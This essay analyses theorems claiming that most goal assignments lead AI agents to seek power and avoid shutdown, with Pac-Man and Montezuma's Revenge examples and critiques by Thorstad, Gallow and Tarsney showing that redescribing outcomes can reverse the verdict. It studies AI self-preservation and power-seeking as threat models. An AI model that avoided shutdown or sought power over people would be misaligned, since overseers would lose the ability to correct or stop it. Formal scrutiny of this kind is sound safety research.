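# How the choice of outcomes and permutations affects retargetability theorems about power-seeking

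## What does a retargetability theorem count?

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, and it is now a leading reason for the worry that capable AI systems will seek power over people. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the hypothesis is appealing because it would let an observer predict part of an agent's behaviour without knowing anything about the agent's final goals.

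Retargetability theorems are one attempt to formalize this hypothesis. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves them for a broad class of decision procedures. Roughly, if changing a procedure's settings can redirect it from a small set of results to a larger one, then most settings lead to the larger set. "Most" has a technical meaning here, which a small example illustrates.

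### Six versions of one goal

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating items and avoiding ghosts. Turner and Tadepalli reduce the game to a single choice with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once; if he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Each ending is an outcome, meaning one item in a list of results that the player can value separately. Outcome set A contains only death, and outcome set B contains the cherry and the apple.

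A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a utility maximiser brings about the outcome with the highest number. The utility function is therefore the parameter, the input that directs the decision. Suppose that death gets 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. An agent with this odd goal goes left and dies. Now keep the three numbers and hand them out to the outcomes in every possible order:

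| Death | Cherry | Apple | Outcome chosen | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | B |

B is optimal for four of the six utility functions because each outcome has utility 10 in two of the six orders, and two of the three outcomes belong to B. The count doesn't depend on which outcomes are fruit.

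A rearrangement of this kind is a permutation of the outcomes. The six permutations of three outcomes form a group. They include the identity, which changes nothing, and the inverse of each permutation, and applying any two in succession gives one of the six. The orbit of a parameter is the set of all versions of it that the permutations produce, so the table shows the whole orbit of (10, 5, 0). Some orbits are smaller: the orbit of (10, 10, 0) has three members, and the orbit of a function that values all outcomes equally has one.

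### Orbit majority

Let θ stand for any parameter and p(B | θ) for the probability that the procedure brings about some outcome in B when θ directs it. A parameter favours B over A when p(B | θ) is strictly greater than p(A | θ). Turner and Tadepalli then define what it means for B to win by a factor of n. In every orbit, the following must hold:

(number of members that favour B) ≥ n × (number of members that favour A).

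This is an orbit majority. It holds in the table with n = 2, since four is twice two. The inequality must hold in each orbit separately, so a large surplus in one orbit cannot make up for a deficit in another.

Orbit members where A and B are equally probable count for neither side. An example is the orbit of (10, 10, 0) for an agent that chooses at random between equally good outcomes. In the two members where death shares the top value with one fruit, A and B each have probability one half. The third member gives both fruits 10 and favours B, so no member favours A. The inequality is then 1 ≥ 2 × 0, which is true even though B is more probable than A in only a third of the orbit. The inequality does imply the weaker statement that B is at least as probable as A in at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit.

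### From redirection to a majority

The theorems derive an orbit majority from the retargetability of a procedure. A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if one permutation turns every parameter that favours A into a parameter that favours B. The utility maximiser in Pac-Man has this property because, whenever death has strictly the highest utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives the cherry strictly the highest. Simple retargetability yields an orbit majority with n = 1, meaning that at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

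For a larger n, the procedure needs n such permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, which must meet three conditions throughout the orbit. Each φᵢ must turn every A-favouring parameter into a B-favouring one. The new parameters must belong to the set of parameters under consideration. And two different permutations must never send A-favouring parameters to the same new parameter, whether they start from the same parameter or different ones.

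The proof that these conditions give an n-fold majority (Theorem 3.6 in the paper) is a short counting argument. Suppose that an orbit has *a* members that favour A. Applying φ₁ to them produces *a* distinct parameters, because a permutation can be undone. The first two conditions ensure that these all favour B and lie in the same orbit. Each of the permutations φ₂ to φₙ likewise produces *a* parameters in the orbit that favour B. The third condition ensures that no two of these batches overlap, so the orbit has at least *n* × *a* members that favour B.

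In Pac-Man, the A-favouring members are (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), with the values in the order death, cherry, apple. Swapping death with the cherry sends them to (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Swapping death with the apple sends them to (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These four results are the last four rows of the table.

The factor n depends on the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule over the same three outcomes under which three of the six members of an orbit favour death. Each of the two swaps turns all three into members that favour fruit, but both swaps produce the same three members, so the count is three against three. Having two swaps that redirect every death-favouring member therefore doesn't give a two-to-one majority when the swaps produce the same members.

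The proof doesn't require the parameter to be a utility function or the agent to want anything. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its parameter and picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers redirects the procedure from death to survival. These five permutations send 1 to five different numbers, so the parameters that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by five to one. A procedure that picks one of the three endings at random, whatever its parameter, also qualifies trivially, because no parameter favours A and there is nothing to redirect. A procedure that always picks death doesn't qualify, because no permutation changes its choice.

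### Copies of the smaller set

Because testing a permutation against every possible parameter would be laborious, Turner and Tadepalli give a condition on the outcome sets themselves. They write each option as a lottery, a list of the probabilities with which it leads to each outcome. Certain death is (1, 0, 0), and a certain cherry is (0, 1, 0). Set B contains n copies of A if there are n permutations, each consisting only of swaps between pairs of outcomes, such that the i-th permutation maps A onto a part Bᵢ of B and leaves the other copies unchanged. For example, the set with the cherry and the apple contains two copies of the set with death.

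A set with more options need not contain a copy of a smaller set. Let A be certain death, and let B consist of two gambles, one with a 30% chance of the cherry and a 70% chance of the apple, the other with these chances reversed. B has more options than A, but it contains no copy of A because relabelling outcomes can never turn a certainty into a gamble. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes. If death gets 10, a maximiser chooses it. If death gets 9, the better gamble is worth at most 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the maximiser still chooses death. A gamble wins only if death gets 0. Four of the six members of this orbit therefore favour the smaller set.

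A further condition is that each permutation that carries A into B must map the menu C, the full set of options open to the agent, onto itself. Suppose the menu has three options: an even gamble between death and the apple (set A), an even gamble between the cherry and the apple (set B), and the cherry for certain, which belongs to neither set. Swapping death and the cherry carries A onto B, but it also turns the certain cherry into certain death, which is not on the menu, so the swap fails the condition. With the utilities 10, 4 and 0, a maximiser makes the following choices across the six permutations.

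| Death | Cherry | Apple | Value of A | Value of B | Certain cherry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 | B |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | neither |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 10 | neither |

A wins by three to one, even though B contains a copy of A. This is because the guaranteed cherry does well in the same cases where B would have done well, and no option on the menu competes with A in this way.

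When both conditions hold, Theorem A.13 covers every rule that selects from the menu using only the options' expected utilities and the number of options. If B contains n copies of A, and the permutations involved preserve the menu, then B has an n-fold orbit majority under any such rule.

This holds because relabelling the outcomes in both an option and the utility function leaves the option's expected utility unchanged. So if a utility function u favours A, then under the permuted function φᵢ·u the copy Bᵢ has the probability that A had under u, and A has the probability that Bᵢ had. The permuted function therefore favours B. The batches also do not overlap. Suppose φᵢ and φⱼ sent two A-favouring functions to the same function w. Since φᵢ moves A's high probability to Bᵢ and leaves Bⱼ's unchanged, Bᵢ must be more probable than Bⱼ under w. The same reasoning applied to φⱼ implies that Bⱼ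 is more probable than Bᵢ, which is a contradiction.

The range of rules is wide. A minimiser picks the option with the lowest expected utility. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with expected utility, at a rate that a "temperature" controls. A satisficer picks at random among all options above some threshold. Turner and Tadepalli ran these rules through the Pac-Man orbit:

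| Rule | Members favouring B | Members favouring A | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimising | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

According to the caption of the paper's table, B is ahead in two-thirds of the orbit under all four rules, but that is wrong for the satisficer. When death has a value of 5 or 10, exactly one fruit also passes the threshold, so the satisficer is as likely to die as to eat. The theorem still holds, because 2 ≥ 2 × 0. An orbit majority can therefore coexist with indifference in most of the orbit.

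The result depends on the rule treating outcomes alike except for the values attached to them. It has little to do with agents being good at getting what they want, since it is the same for minimisers and maximisers.

### The earlier theorems and the meaning of power

These results generalise a set of theorems about optimal behaviour from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; usually dated to its publication in 2021). The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between finitely many states by taking actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The outcomes here are states, and each option is a record of how much time a policy spends in each state.

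One consequence concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent could remain forever in a given state but could also settle somewhere else, then in every orbit of reward functions, at least as many members favour settling elsewhere as favour settling in that state. Shutdown is often such a state in these models, and an agent that enters it cannot leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, as they tend to avoid the "game over" screen in Pac-Man.

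The earlier paper defined "most" as the orbit majority with n = 1 and left open whether more symmetries would give a stronger definition; the 2022 paper showed that they do. In a toy environment with one shutdown state and three other states in which the agent can remain, the earlier theorems show that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of every orbit, and the later ones raise that bound to three-quarters. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation that contains both papers, Turner (2022) describes the addition as showing that the more power is at stake, the greater the share of parameter settings that lead to seeking it.

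Power has a formal definition in the earlier paper, under the name POWER. Start from a probability distribution over reward functions. For each reward function, work out the best total the agent could achieve from a given state, leaving out the reward for the state it already occupies, over which it has no control. Average these totals over the distribution, and rescale the result so that it stays finite when the agent cares about the far future. In symbols, with V* for the optimal value and γ for the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count:

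POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)] over reward functions R.

If each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. POWER depends on the distribution, though. If all the probability lies on a reward function that values only shutdown, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore also compare states across whole orbits of distributions.

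An action can also lead to a state with higher POWER and yet be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER averages how well the agent can do, whereas an orbit majority depends only on which option wins. A retargetability theorem is about orbit majorities, and POWER does not appear in its statement. The link to power comes from how the sets are interpreted. B is larger because staying alive leaves more options open to the agent, so Turner and Tadepalli describe choosing B as seeking power.

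### From a count to a forecast

An orbit majority is a count of parameters, and it becomes a probability only with an extra assumption about how likely each parameter is. Suppose a designer gives an agent the utilities (10, 5, 0) with probability 0.9 and each of the other five versions with probability 0.02. Four of the six versions still favour B, but the agent chooses death with probability 0.92. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" weighs all members of an orbit equally, while people may be more likely to specify some than others.

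Tarsney offers a reason for equal weights. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to expect a given utility to belong to one outcome more than to another, and so should regard every assignment of utilities as exactly as likely as any of its permutations. Under such an invariant distribution, an n-fold majority makes a B-favouring parameter at least n times as probable as an A-favouring one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has and not on permutations of them. On the most natural reading, Thorstad argues, the theorems matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values. This objection does not affect the mathematics, but it does mean that any forecast about real systems needs a separate argument about how those systems acquire their goals.

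The modeller supplies two inputs before probabilities enter. The first is the list of outcomes, which determines how many places values can move between, how large A and B are, and whether B contains copies of A. Death is a single outcome in the Pac-Man example, but a modeller could have listed several kinds of death separately. The second input is the set of permutations that act on the parameters. Turner and Tadepalli define orbits by the full group, which has d × (d − 1) × … × 1 members for d outcomes, though a smaller group would divide the same parameters into different orbits. The theorems take both inputs as given. The proofs don't settle whether anything makes one choice of outcomes and permutations correct, or how much the conclusion about power-seeking would change under a different choice.

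## Can redescribing the outcomes reverse the verdict?

The Pac-Man example has one outcome for death and two for fruit. Another modeller could describe the same game with a single fruit outcome, or with three death outcomes, one for each ghost that might catch the player. Either choice would change the share of the orbit that favours survival without changing the game or the agent.

### The count for any list

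Suppose that A contains m outcomes and B contains k, that the agent can bring about any of them with certainty, and that no two utilities are equal. There are (m + k)! ways to hand out the utilities, where the exclamation mark stands for the product of all whole numbers up to that number. A given outcome gets the highest utility in (m + k − 1)! of them, because the remaining utilities can go to the remaining outcomes in any order. A maximiser chooses B whenever the highest utility falls on one of B's k outcomes, so B's share of the orbit is

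k × (m + k − 1)! / (m + k)! = k/(m + k).

| Description of the game | Outcomes in A (m) | Outcomes in B (k) | Share that favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, cherry, apple | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Cherry and apple merged | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Death split into three screens | 3 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Every outcome split into three | 3 | 6 | 2/3 |

Merging the two fruits into one outcome removes the majority for survival, and splitting death into enough outcomes reverses it. Splitting changes the verdict only if some outcomes are split into more parts than others.

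The theorem holds under every description of the outcomes, but the option it favors can change. With three death screens, swapping two of them with the cherry and the apple maps the fruit set onto part of the death set and leaves the menu unchanged. The death set therefore contains a copy of the fruit set, so by the same theorem the orbit majority now favors death instead of survival.

Redescribing the outcomes can reverse the verdict even when the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent values the cherry at 10, death at 5 and the apple at 0. On the original list, its utility function is (5, 10, 0), in the order death, cherry, apple, and four of the six functions in its orbit give a fruit the highest value. On the list with three death screens, the same goal becomes (5, 5, 5, 10, 0). This function has 20 distinct permutations, of which 12 give a death screen the highest value and 8 give it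 to a fruit.

Some of those 20 functions express goals that the original list could not. In (10, 5, 5, 5, 0), for example, the agent values one death screen most and the other two as much as the cherry. The six functions of the original orbit now fall into three separate orbits, one for each value that death can have, because a permutation cannot turn three 5s into three 10s. The agent still goes for the cherry, but the modeller now compares its function with a different set of alternatives.

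Thorstad gives an example in which adding outcomes seems irrelevant to behaviour. A person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her values these outcomes at 1 and −100. One of the two permutations favours robbery. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations that favour a crime to three-quarters, but having more crimes to choose from hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Anyone who reads orbit shares as probabilities has to explain why the added outcomes should make a crime more probable. Turner has replied that the number of death states is an empirical matter. Some rules of choice ignore duplicate outcomes, but they need a test for what counts as a duplicate.

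### Rewards for actions and rewards for consequences

The 2022 paper contains a reversal of this kind. Its main worked example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses deadly traps and collects treasure. The player has five actions at the start: up, down, left, right and jump. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that "down", which takes the player down a ladder, is the only first action that doesn't lead to death.

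The first case is an agent that gets a reward for the action itself and picks the action with the highest reward, so the outcomes are the five actions. Four of them are fatal and only "down" is not, so a fatal action has the highest reward in 96 of the 120 possible orders. Turner and Tadepalli prove the corresponding four-to-one orbit majority for actions other than "down".

The verdict reverses if the rewards are attached to what the player observes much later, because a living player can reach far more screens than a dead one. If, for illustration, each of the four fatal actions leads to its own death screen and "down" gives access to 96 later screens, the formula gives survival 96 of 100 shares. Then 96% of each orbit of distinct rewards favours "down", the one safe move, whereas 80% favours a fatal move when the rewards are attached to actions.

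Both counts are correct because they concern different families of goals. A reward on later screens determines how good each first action is, but it cannot produce every pattern of action values. Suppose that all the fatal actions lead to the same death screen, worth 2, and that the best screen open to a survivor is worth 9. "Down" is then worth 9 and the other four actions are worth 2 each. Swapping the values of "down" and "jump" makes "jump" worth 9 while the other fatal actions are still worth 2. Since all four fatal actions end on the same screen, no reward on later screens can produce this pattern. Permuting action values therefore includes agents that care how they die, or which button they press, even when the consequences are identical.

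Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions among the cases where their results are not concerning or do not apply, commenting that it "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful". The second half fits their account of why people build retargetable systems. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains an agent through rewards, is useful to the extent that it can train the agent to do a task such as cleaning a room, and a good algorithm isn't restricted to one task. Being able to redirect only an agent's first button press would be of little use.

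This is a reason to list consequences instead of actions, but it doesn't determine how finely to list them. In their main analysis of the game, Turner and Tadepalli compare the screens the player can see after 1,000 steps by staying in the first room with those that require leaving it. Leaving wins by a factor of at least the number of leaving screens divided by the number of staying screens, rounded down. They explain that leaving makes far more screens possible partly because it allows more combinations of points and more arrangements of the inventory. If leaving made 1,000 screens possible and staying made 10, the guaranteed factor would be 100. A modeller who ignored the score and the inventory and counted only rooms would compare the number of rooms beyond the first with one. Leaving would still win, but probably by a much smaller guaranteed factor.

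### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the sensitivity to splitting as an objection to the 2021 theorems. Turner and colleagues illustrate those theorems with a small environment in which the agent's first move takes it irreversibly into a left room, a right room or shutdown. One of the theorems compares two actions that lead to regions the agent cannot otherwise reach. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures available after the other, the action with more futures has an orbit majority. Shutdown leads to only one future, and the futures available in each room include a copy of it, so entering either room has an orbit majority over shutdown.

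Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can step from any of these states to any other, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem favours entering it.

A simplified version shows how the verdict reverses. Suppose the agent will settle in one state forever, the rooms offer three such states, and Dreamland offers D. If the rewards are distinct, Dreamland's share of the orbit is D/(D + 3). When D is 1, Dreamland is ordinary shutdown and its share is a quarter. The share rises to half when D is 3 and nine-tenths when D is 27. The companion theorem about POWER also applies, because it uses the same condition about copies. Dreamland therefore has at least as much POWER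 as either room for most permutations of any distribution over rewards, so an agent that shuts itself in Dreamland has sought power in this technical sense.

Thorstad presents the case as a dilemma. A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad argues that the threat is then not durable, because people could remove it by teaching artificial agents about Dreamland. People could persuade an agent to count sheep even if nobody could persuade it to shut down.

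The best reply is that the remedy works only under demanding conditions. The theorem supports entering Dreamland only if an agent that stays outside loses access to it. If the agent could enter tomorrow just as well as today, staying outside would preserve every future in Dreamland and add others. An agent that maximises average reward over an unlimited future would lose nothing by waiting. The designers would also need Dreamland to offer more outcomes than the agent could reach in the outside world, and they would need an agent whose goals could be about any of the internal states as easily as about events outside. A defender can add that a remedy for a threat doesn't refute a theorem about what happens without the remedy. That is fair, but Thorstad is criticising the use of the theorem in an argument for existential risk, where an easy remedy would matter, though these conditions make it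 doubtful that the remedy is easy.

The defender could instead deny that a sophisticated agent would enter Dreamland, since it would notice that the states there are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a thousand sheep-counting states matter no more to the agent than one shutdown state, then a model that represents shutdown as a single state is no evidence that agents will avoid it. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier working paper, adds that the defender must then discuss how agents evaluate states, and so can no longer use most of the theorems' results.

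Someone who denies that agents would enter Dreamland can merge the similar states and count again. If Dreamland becomes one outcome and the three states in the rooms remain distinct, avoiding Dreamland wins by three to one, and the theorems apply to the merged list as they did to the original. But the merging needs to be justified. An agent might also regard the states in the rooms as much alike, and merging those too would produce a tie. The sheep-counting states may also have similar but unequal values. If they are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.8 and a room is worth 0, swapping the room's value with one of theirs produces a goal that no longer treats the sheep-counting states alike. The defender therefore needs evidence about which differences the agent cares about, which the theorem does not provide. Denying that agents would enter Dreamland thus requires more justification than accepting that they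 would.

### Who picks the death screen?

Splitting death into three screens gives it 3/5 of the orbit only if the agent can choose its screen. If the agent can choose to die but the game then picks one of the three screens at random, death is a single option, the lottery (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0). The first three entries are the probabilities of the screens, and the last two are those of the cherry and the apple.

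Relabelling cannot turn this gamble into a guaranteed fruit, so neither set contains a copy of the other, and the theorem doesn't apply in either direction. Turner and Tadepalli write that if Montezuma's Revenge had random events, "the analysis would proceed similarly". That holds only if the lotteries on the two sides match. They would match here if each fruit also came with one of three equally likely backgrounds, because a permutation could then swap three death screens with three versions of the cherry.

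When only death is random, the verdict differs between orbits. The table shows how many permutations favour each side for a maximiser that breaks ties at random.

| The five utilities | Distinct permutations | Agent picks the screen: death / fruit / tie | Chance picks the screen: death / fruit / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 3 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 120 | 72 / 48 / 0 | 36 / 84 / 0 |
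| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 2 |

With the utilities 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, death is worth 1/3 whenever the 1 falls on any of the three screens, and both fruits are then worth 0. Death wins in three of the five permutations, just as it does when the agent picks the screen. With four 1s and a single 0, a 0 on any of the screens reduces death's value to 2/3, and fruit wins. A 0 on a fruit leaves death tied with the other fruit. An orbit majority must hold in every orbit, so neither death nor fruit has one. When the agent picks the screen, its choice depends only on the order of the utilities, but when the screen is random, the sizes of the gaps between them matter too.

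A probability distribution over goals can still yield a verdict when different orbits give different verdicts. Suppose each utility is drawn independently from the same normal distribution with variance 1. This distribution over goals is invariant because swapping the draws doesn't change their joint probabilities. If death leads to m equally likely screens, its expected utility is the average of m draws, which has variance 1/m.

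Death is the best option if it beats both the cherry and the apple, so the calculation turns on two differences: death's value minus the cherry's, and death's value minus the apple's. Each difference has a variance of 1 + 1/m. Because death's value appears in both, they have a covariance of 1/m, and the correlation between them is

(1/m) / (1 + 1/m) = 1/(m + 1).

Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). The probability that death is best is therefore

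1/4 + arcsin(1/(m + 1))/(2π).

| Death screens (m) | Agent picks the screen: m/(m + 2) | Chance picks the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.290 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.264 |
| No upper limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0.250 |

Splitting death into many screens makes death the best option more often if the agent chooses the screen, because the agent gets its favourite and the best of many draws is usually high. If chance picks the screen, the split makes death the best option less often, because death is then worth the average of the screens' utilities, which is usually close to the middle of the distribution. With very many screens, this average is almost exactly the mean utility, so death is best only when the cherry and the apple both fall below the mean, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

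This result depends partly on the normal distribution. Suppose instead that all utilities are positive and usually differ from one another by many orders of magnitude. The largest then still exceeds the others after division by three. With three random death screens and two fruits, the probability that death is best therefore approaches 3/5, the same as when the agent picks the screen. Such goals resemble the utilities 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, where only one outcome matters much. A random split therefore makes death less attractive to agents with moderate preferences, but not necessarily to agents with a single overriding aim.

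### Desires about whole worlds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow offers a way to fix the level of detail. Gallow lists the ways the world could be, for all the agent is in a position to know. These "worlds" are as specific as the agent's uncertainty permits. Gallow assigns each world W a number D(W), which measures how well W satisfies the agent's desires. If P_A(W) is the probability that act A leads to W, the act's expected utility is the sum of P_A(W) × D(W) over all worlds.

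Gallow distinguishes small-world decisions, in which two different acts might lead to the same world, from grand-world decisions, in which no two acts can. The description of a small world therefore omits at least which act the agent chose. Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right choice for predicting real agents, which might care about what they do as well as the results. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize humanity's atoms, and the modeller shouldn't exclude this preference in advance.

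Nobody knows what the agent wants, so Gallow draws its desires at random. The values of the worlds are independent, have a common mean, and are each distributed symmetrically about it. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different expected consequences, however finely the modeller divides the worlds. Splitting death into separate screens therefore doesn't change the probability that the agent prefers a single act that leads to death over a single act that leads to the cherry.

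With three or more acts, the probability of being the best of all can differ between acts even though every pair is evenly matched. Here Gallow adds the assumption that the values of all worlds come from the same normal distribution. The uncertainty about an act's expected utility is then proportional to the act's "magnitude", which is

√(the sum of P_A(W)² over all worlds).

An act that leads to one world for certain has a magnitude of 1, while one that leads to three equally likely worlds has a magnitude of √(3 × 1/9), or about 0.58. Gallow says that an act with a greater magnitude leaves less to chance, and proves that in any grand-world decision, all else being equal, the probability that an act is best rises with its magnitude. In one illustration with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. The act that leaves the least to chance is also the most likely to be the worst,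 because its expected utility varies more in both directions.

Death with m random screens is an instance of this result, since its magnitude is 1/√m while each fruit has a magnitude of 1. The calculation extends to a game in which the fruits are uncertain as well. If death leads to m equally likely worlds and each fruit leads to j, the correlation becomes j/(m + j), and death is best with probability

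1/4 + arcsin(j/(m + j))/(2π).

When m and j are equal, the probability that death is best is 1/3, whatever their size. For example, a coin toss in a distant galaxy that the agent knows nothing about would double both numbers but leave the probability at 1/3. But if death leads to one world and each fruit to three, the probability rises to 0.385, because survival is now less predictable than death. Gallow similarly argues that if a real system is novel and disruptive, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending its life.

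Under Gallow's assumptions about desires, splits left to chance can move death's probability of being best only between 1/4 and 1/2, so death can never be more likely to be best than the two fruits together. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision among n acts, each act is best with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/4 for three acts. The upper limit is 1/2 because any two acts are evenly matched, and death cannot beat both fruits more often than it beats the cherry alone. This upper limit does not apply to splits that the agent controls, because each adds an act. The 3/5 for a random death screen under lopsided goals is also above 1/2, but such goals violate the assumption that values are as likely to lie above the mean as below it.

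The number of outcomes matters again in Gallow's model when the agent can plan several steps ahead. Suppose that each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Gallow stipulates that the worlds record only the agent's choices and the prize it receives. Every plan then leaves equally little to chance, and with N prizes the agent waits on the first day with probability (N − 1)/N, since all but one of the prizes require waiting. This is the same kind of count as in the Pac-Man example, and a modeller could reverse the result by distinguishing a thousand ways of receiving the first day's prize and letting the agent choose among them.

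Gallow warns that an agent can tend towards more choices without tending towards survival. For example, an agent might choose between a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, and Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Because most plans begin with roulette, an agent that settles on the best plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play at least once than to take the safe option immediately. This result depends on treating survival after one round, after two rounds and so on as separate outcomes. With only two outcomes, alive and dead, half of the preference orders favour being alive. Agents with those preferences take the safe option at once, and the rest play until they die, so the tendency towards roulette disappears.

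Tarsney defends the advantage of survival against sceptics such as Gallow and Thorstad without counting death screens. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so death leaves it with one lottery over how the rest of the world turns out. If a surviving agent could obtain the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers everything that death offers and usually more. The best lottery after survival is then at least as good as the one after death for every utility function, and strictly better for some. Tarsney assumes that the agent's utility function is drawn from an invariant distribution that gives every range of utility functions some probability and complete indifference zero probability. Such an agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries. Describing the outside world in more detail doesn't weaken the argument, since the survivor can still obtain the same lottery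 over the more detailed outcomes by doing nothing.

The survivor can match the dead agent's lottery only if the outcomes don't record whether the agent is alive, and Tarsney acknowledges that the match involves some idealization. In Pac-Man, death is an outcome, and no survivor can bring it about. In Gallow's grand worlds, no outcome of living is also an outcome of dying. The survivor's lotteries can then include at most a relabelled version of the dead agent's lottery.

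For relabelled sets, Tarsney proves only that survival is at least as likely as death, and gives an example in which a larger set has no advantage. Over three outcomes, one act leads to the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is the same lottery with two outcomes swapped, and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Both of these beat the first act exactly when the agent prefers the second outcome to the first. Adding the extra option to the swapped lottery therefore never changes which act the agent prefers, so the two acts are equally likely.

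A relabelled version of the lottery that follows death may also fail to exist. If death leads to three equally likely screens, a survivor needs three other outcomes to randomise over, but has only the cherry and the apple. Adding an orange is enough to restore the weak advantage. One utility of 1 and five of 0 can be assigned to the six outcomes in six distinct permutations, of which three put the 1 on a death screen and three put it on a fruit.

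## What happens when an outcome includes the whole history?

Most of the outcomes counted so far are endings, such as a death screen or a piece of fruit. Turner and Tadepalli also allow an outcome to be a trajectory, the whole sequence of events that leads to an ending. Using trajectories splits each ending into one outcome for each route to it. The conclusion about survival then depends on how many different histories a dead agent can still have.

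### A blog that nobody reads

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 theorems, described a student who must choose between going straight to college and taking a gap year. A commenter named Ofer later supposed that the student also writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads, and that the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, because they produce different blogs. If the student always has the same number of actions to choose from, the graph of states becomes a tree with a constant branching factor.

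Ofer put this case to Turner in *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where Turner, writing as TurnTrout, was defending POWER as a good match for the ordinary idea of power. On such a tree it is a poor match. If each state's reward is drawn independently from one distribution, a state's POWER depends only on the shape of the tree beyond it, which is the same for all states at the same step. Enrolling at college and spending the year in bed would therefore give the student equal POWER.

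POWER isn't equal in all states of a finite tree, although Ofer sometimes puts the point that strongly. For example, in a tree with two actions and two steps, the agent reaches one of four final states and stays there forever. If the rewards are random draws between 0 and 1 and the agent is very far-sighted, POWER is 4/5 at the start (the average of the highest of four draws), 2/3 after one step and 1/2 at the end. The weaker claim is enough for Ofer's purpose, because an agent choosing between two actions compares the states it would occupy at the same moment.

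### A log that runs after death

A two-step game shows what the blog does to an orbit majority. The agent first chooses whether to die or live, and then presses left or right. A living agent gets outcome *a* by pressing left and outcome *b* by pressing right. A dead agent's press changes nothing. (Dead agents press buttons here because the standard model lets an agent in a shutdown state go on choosing actions, all of which lead back to that state.)

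| What an outcome records | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after living | Share of the orbit that favours survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The ending and a log that stops at death | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The ending and a log that keeps running | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

With the running log, the four outcomes are "dead, pressed left", "dead, pressed right", *a* and *b*. The log also raises POWER after dying from 1/2 to 2/3, which equals POWER after living.

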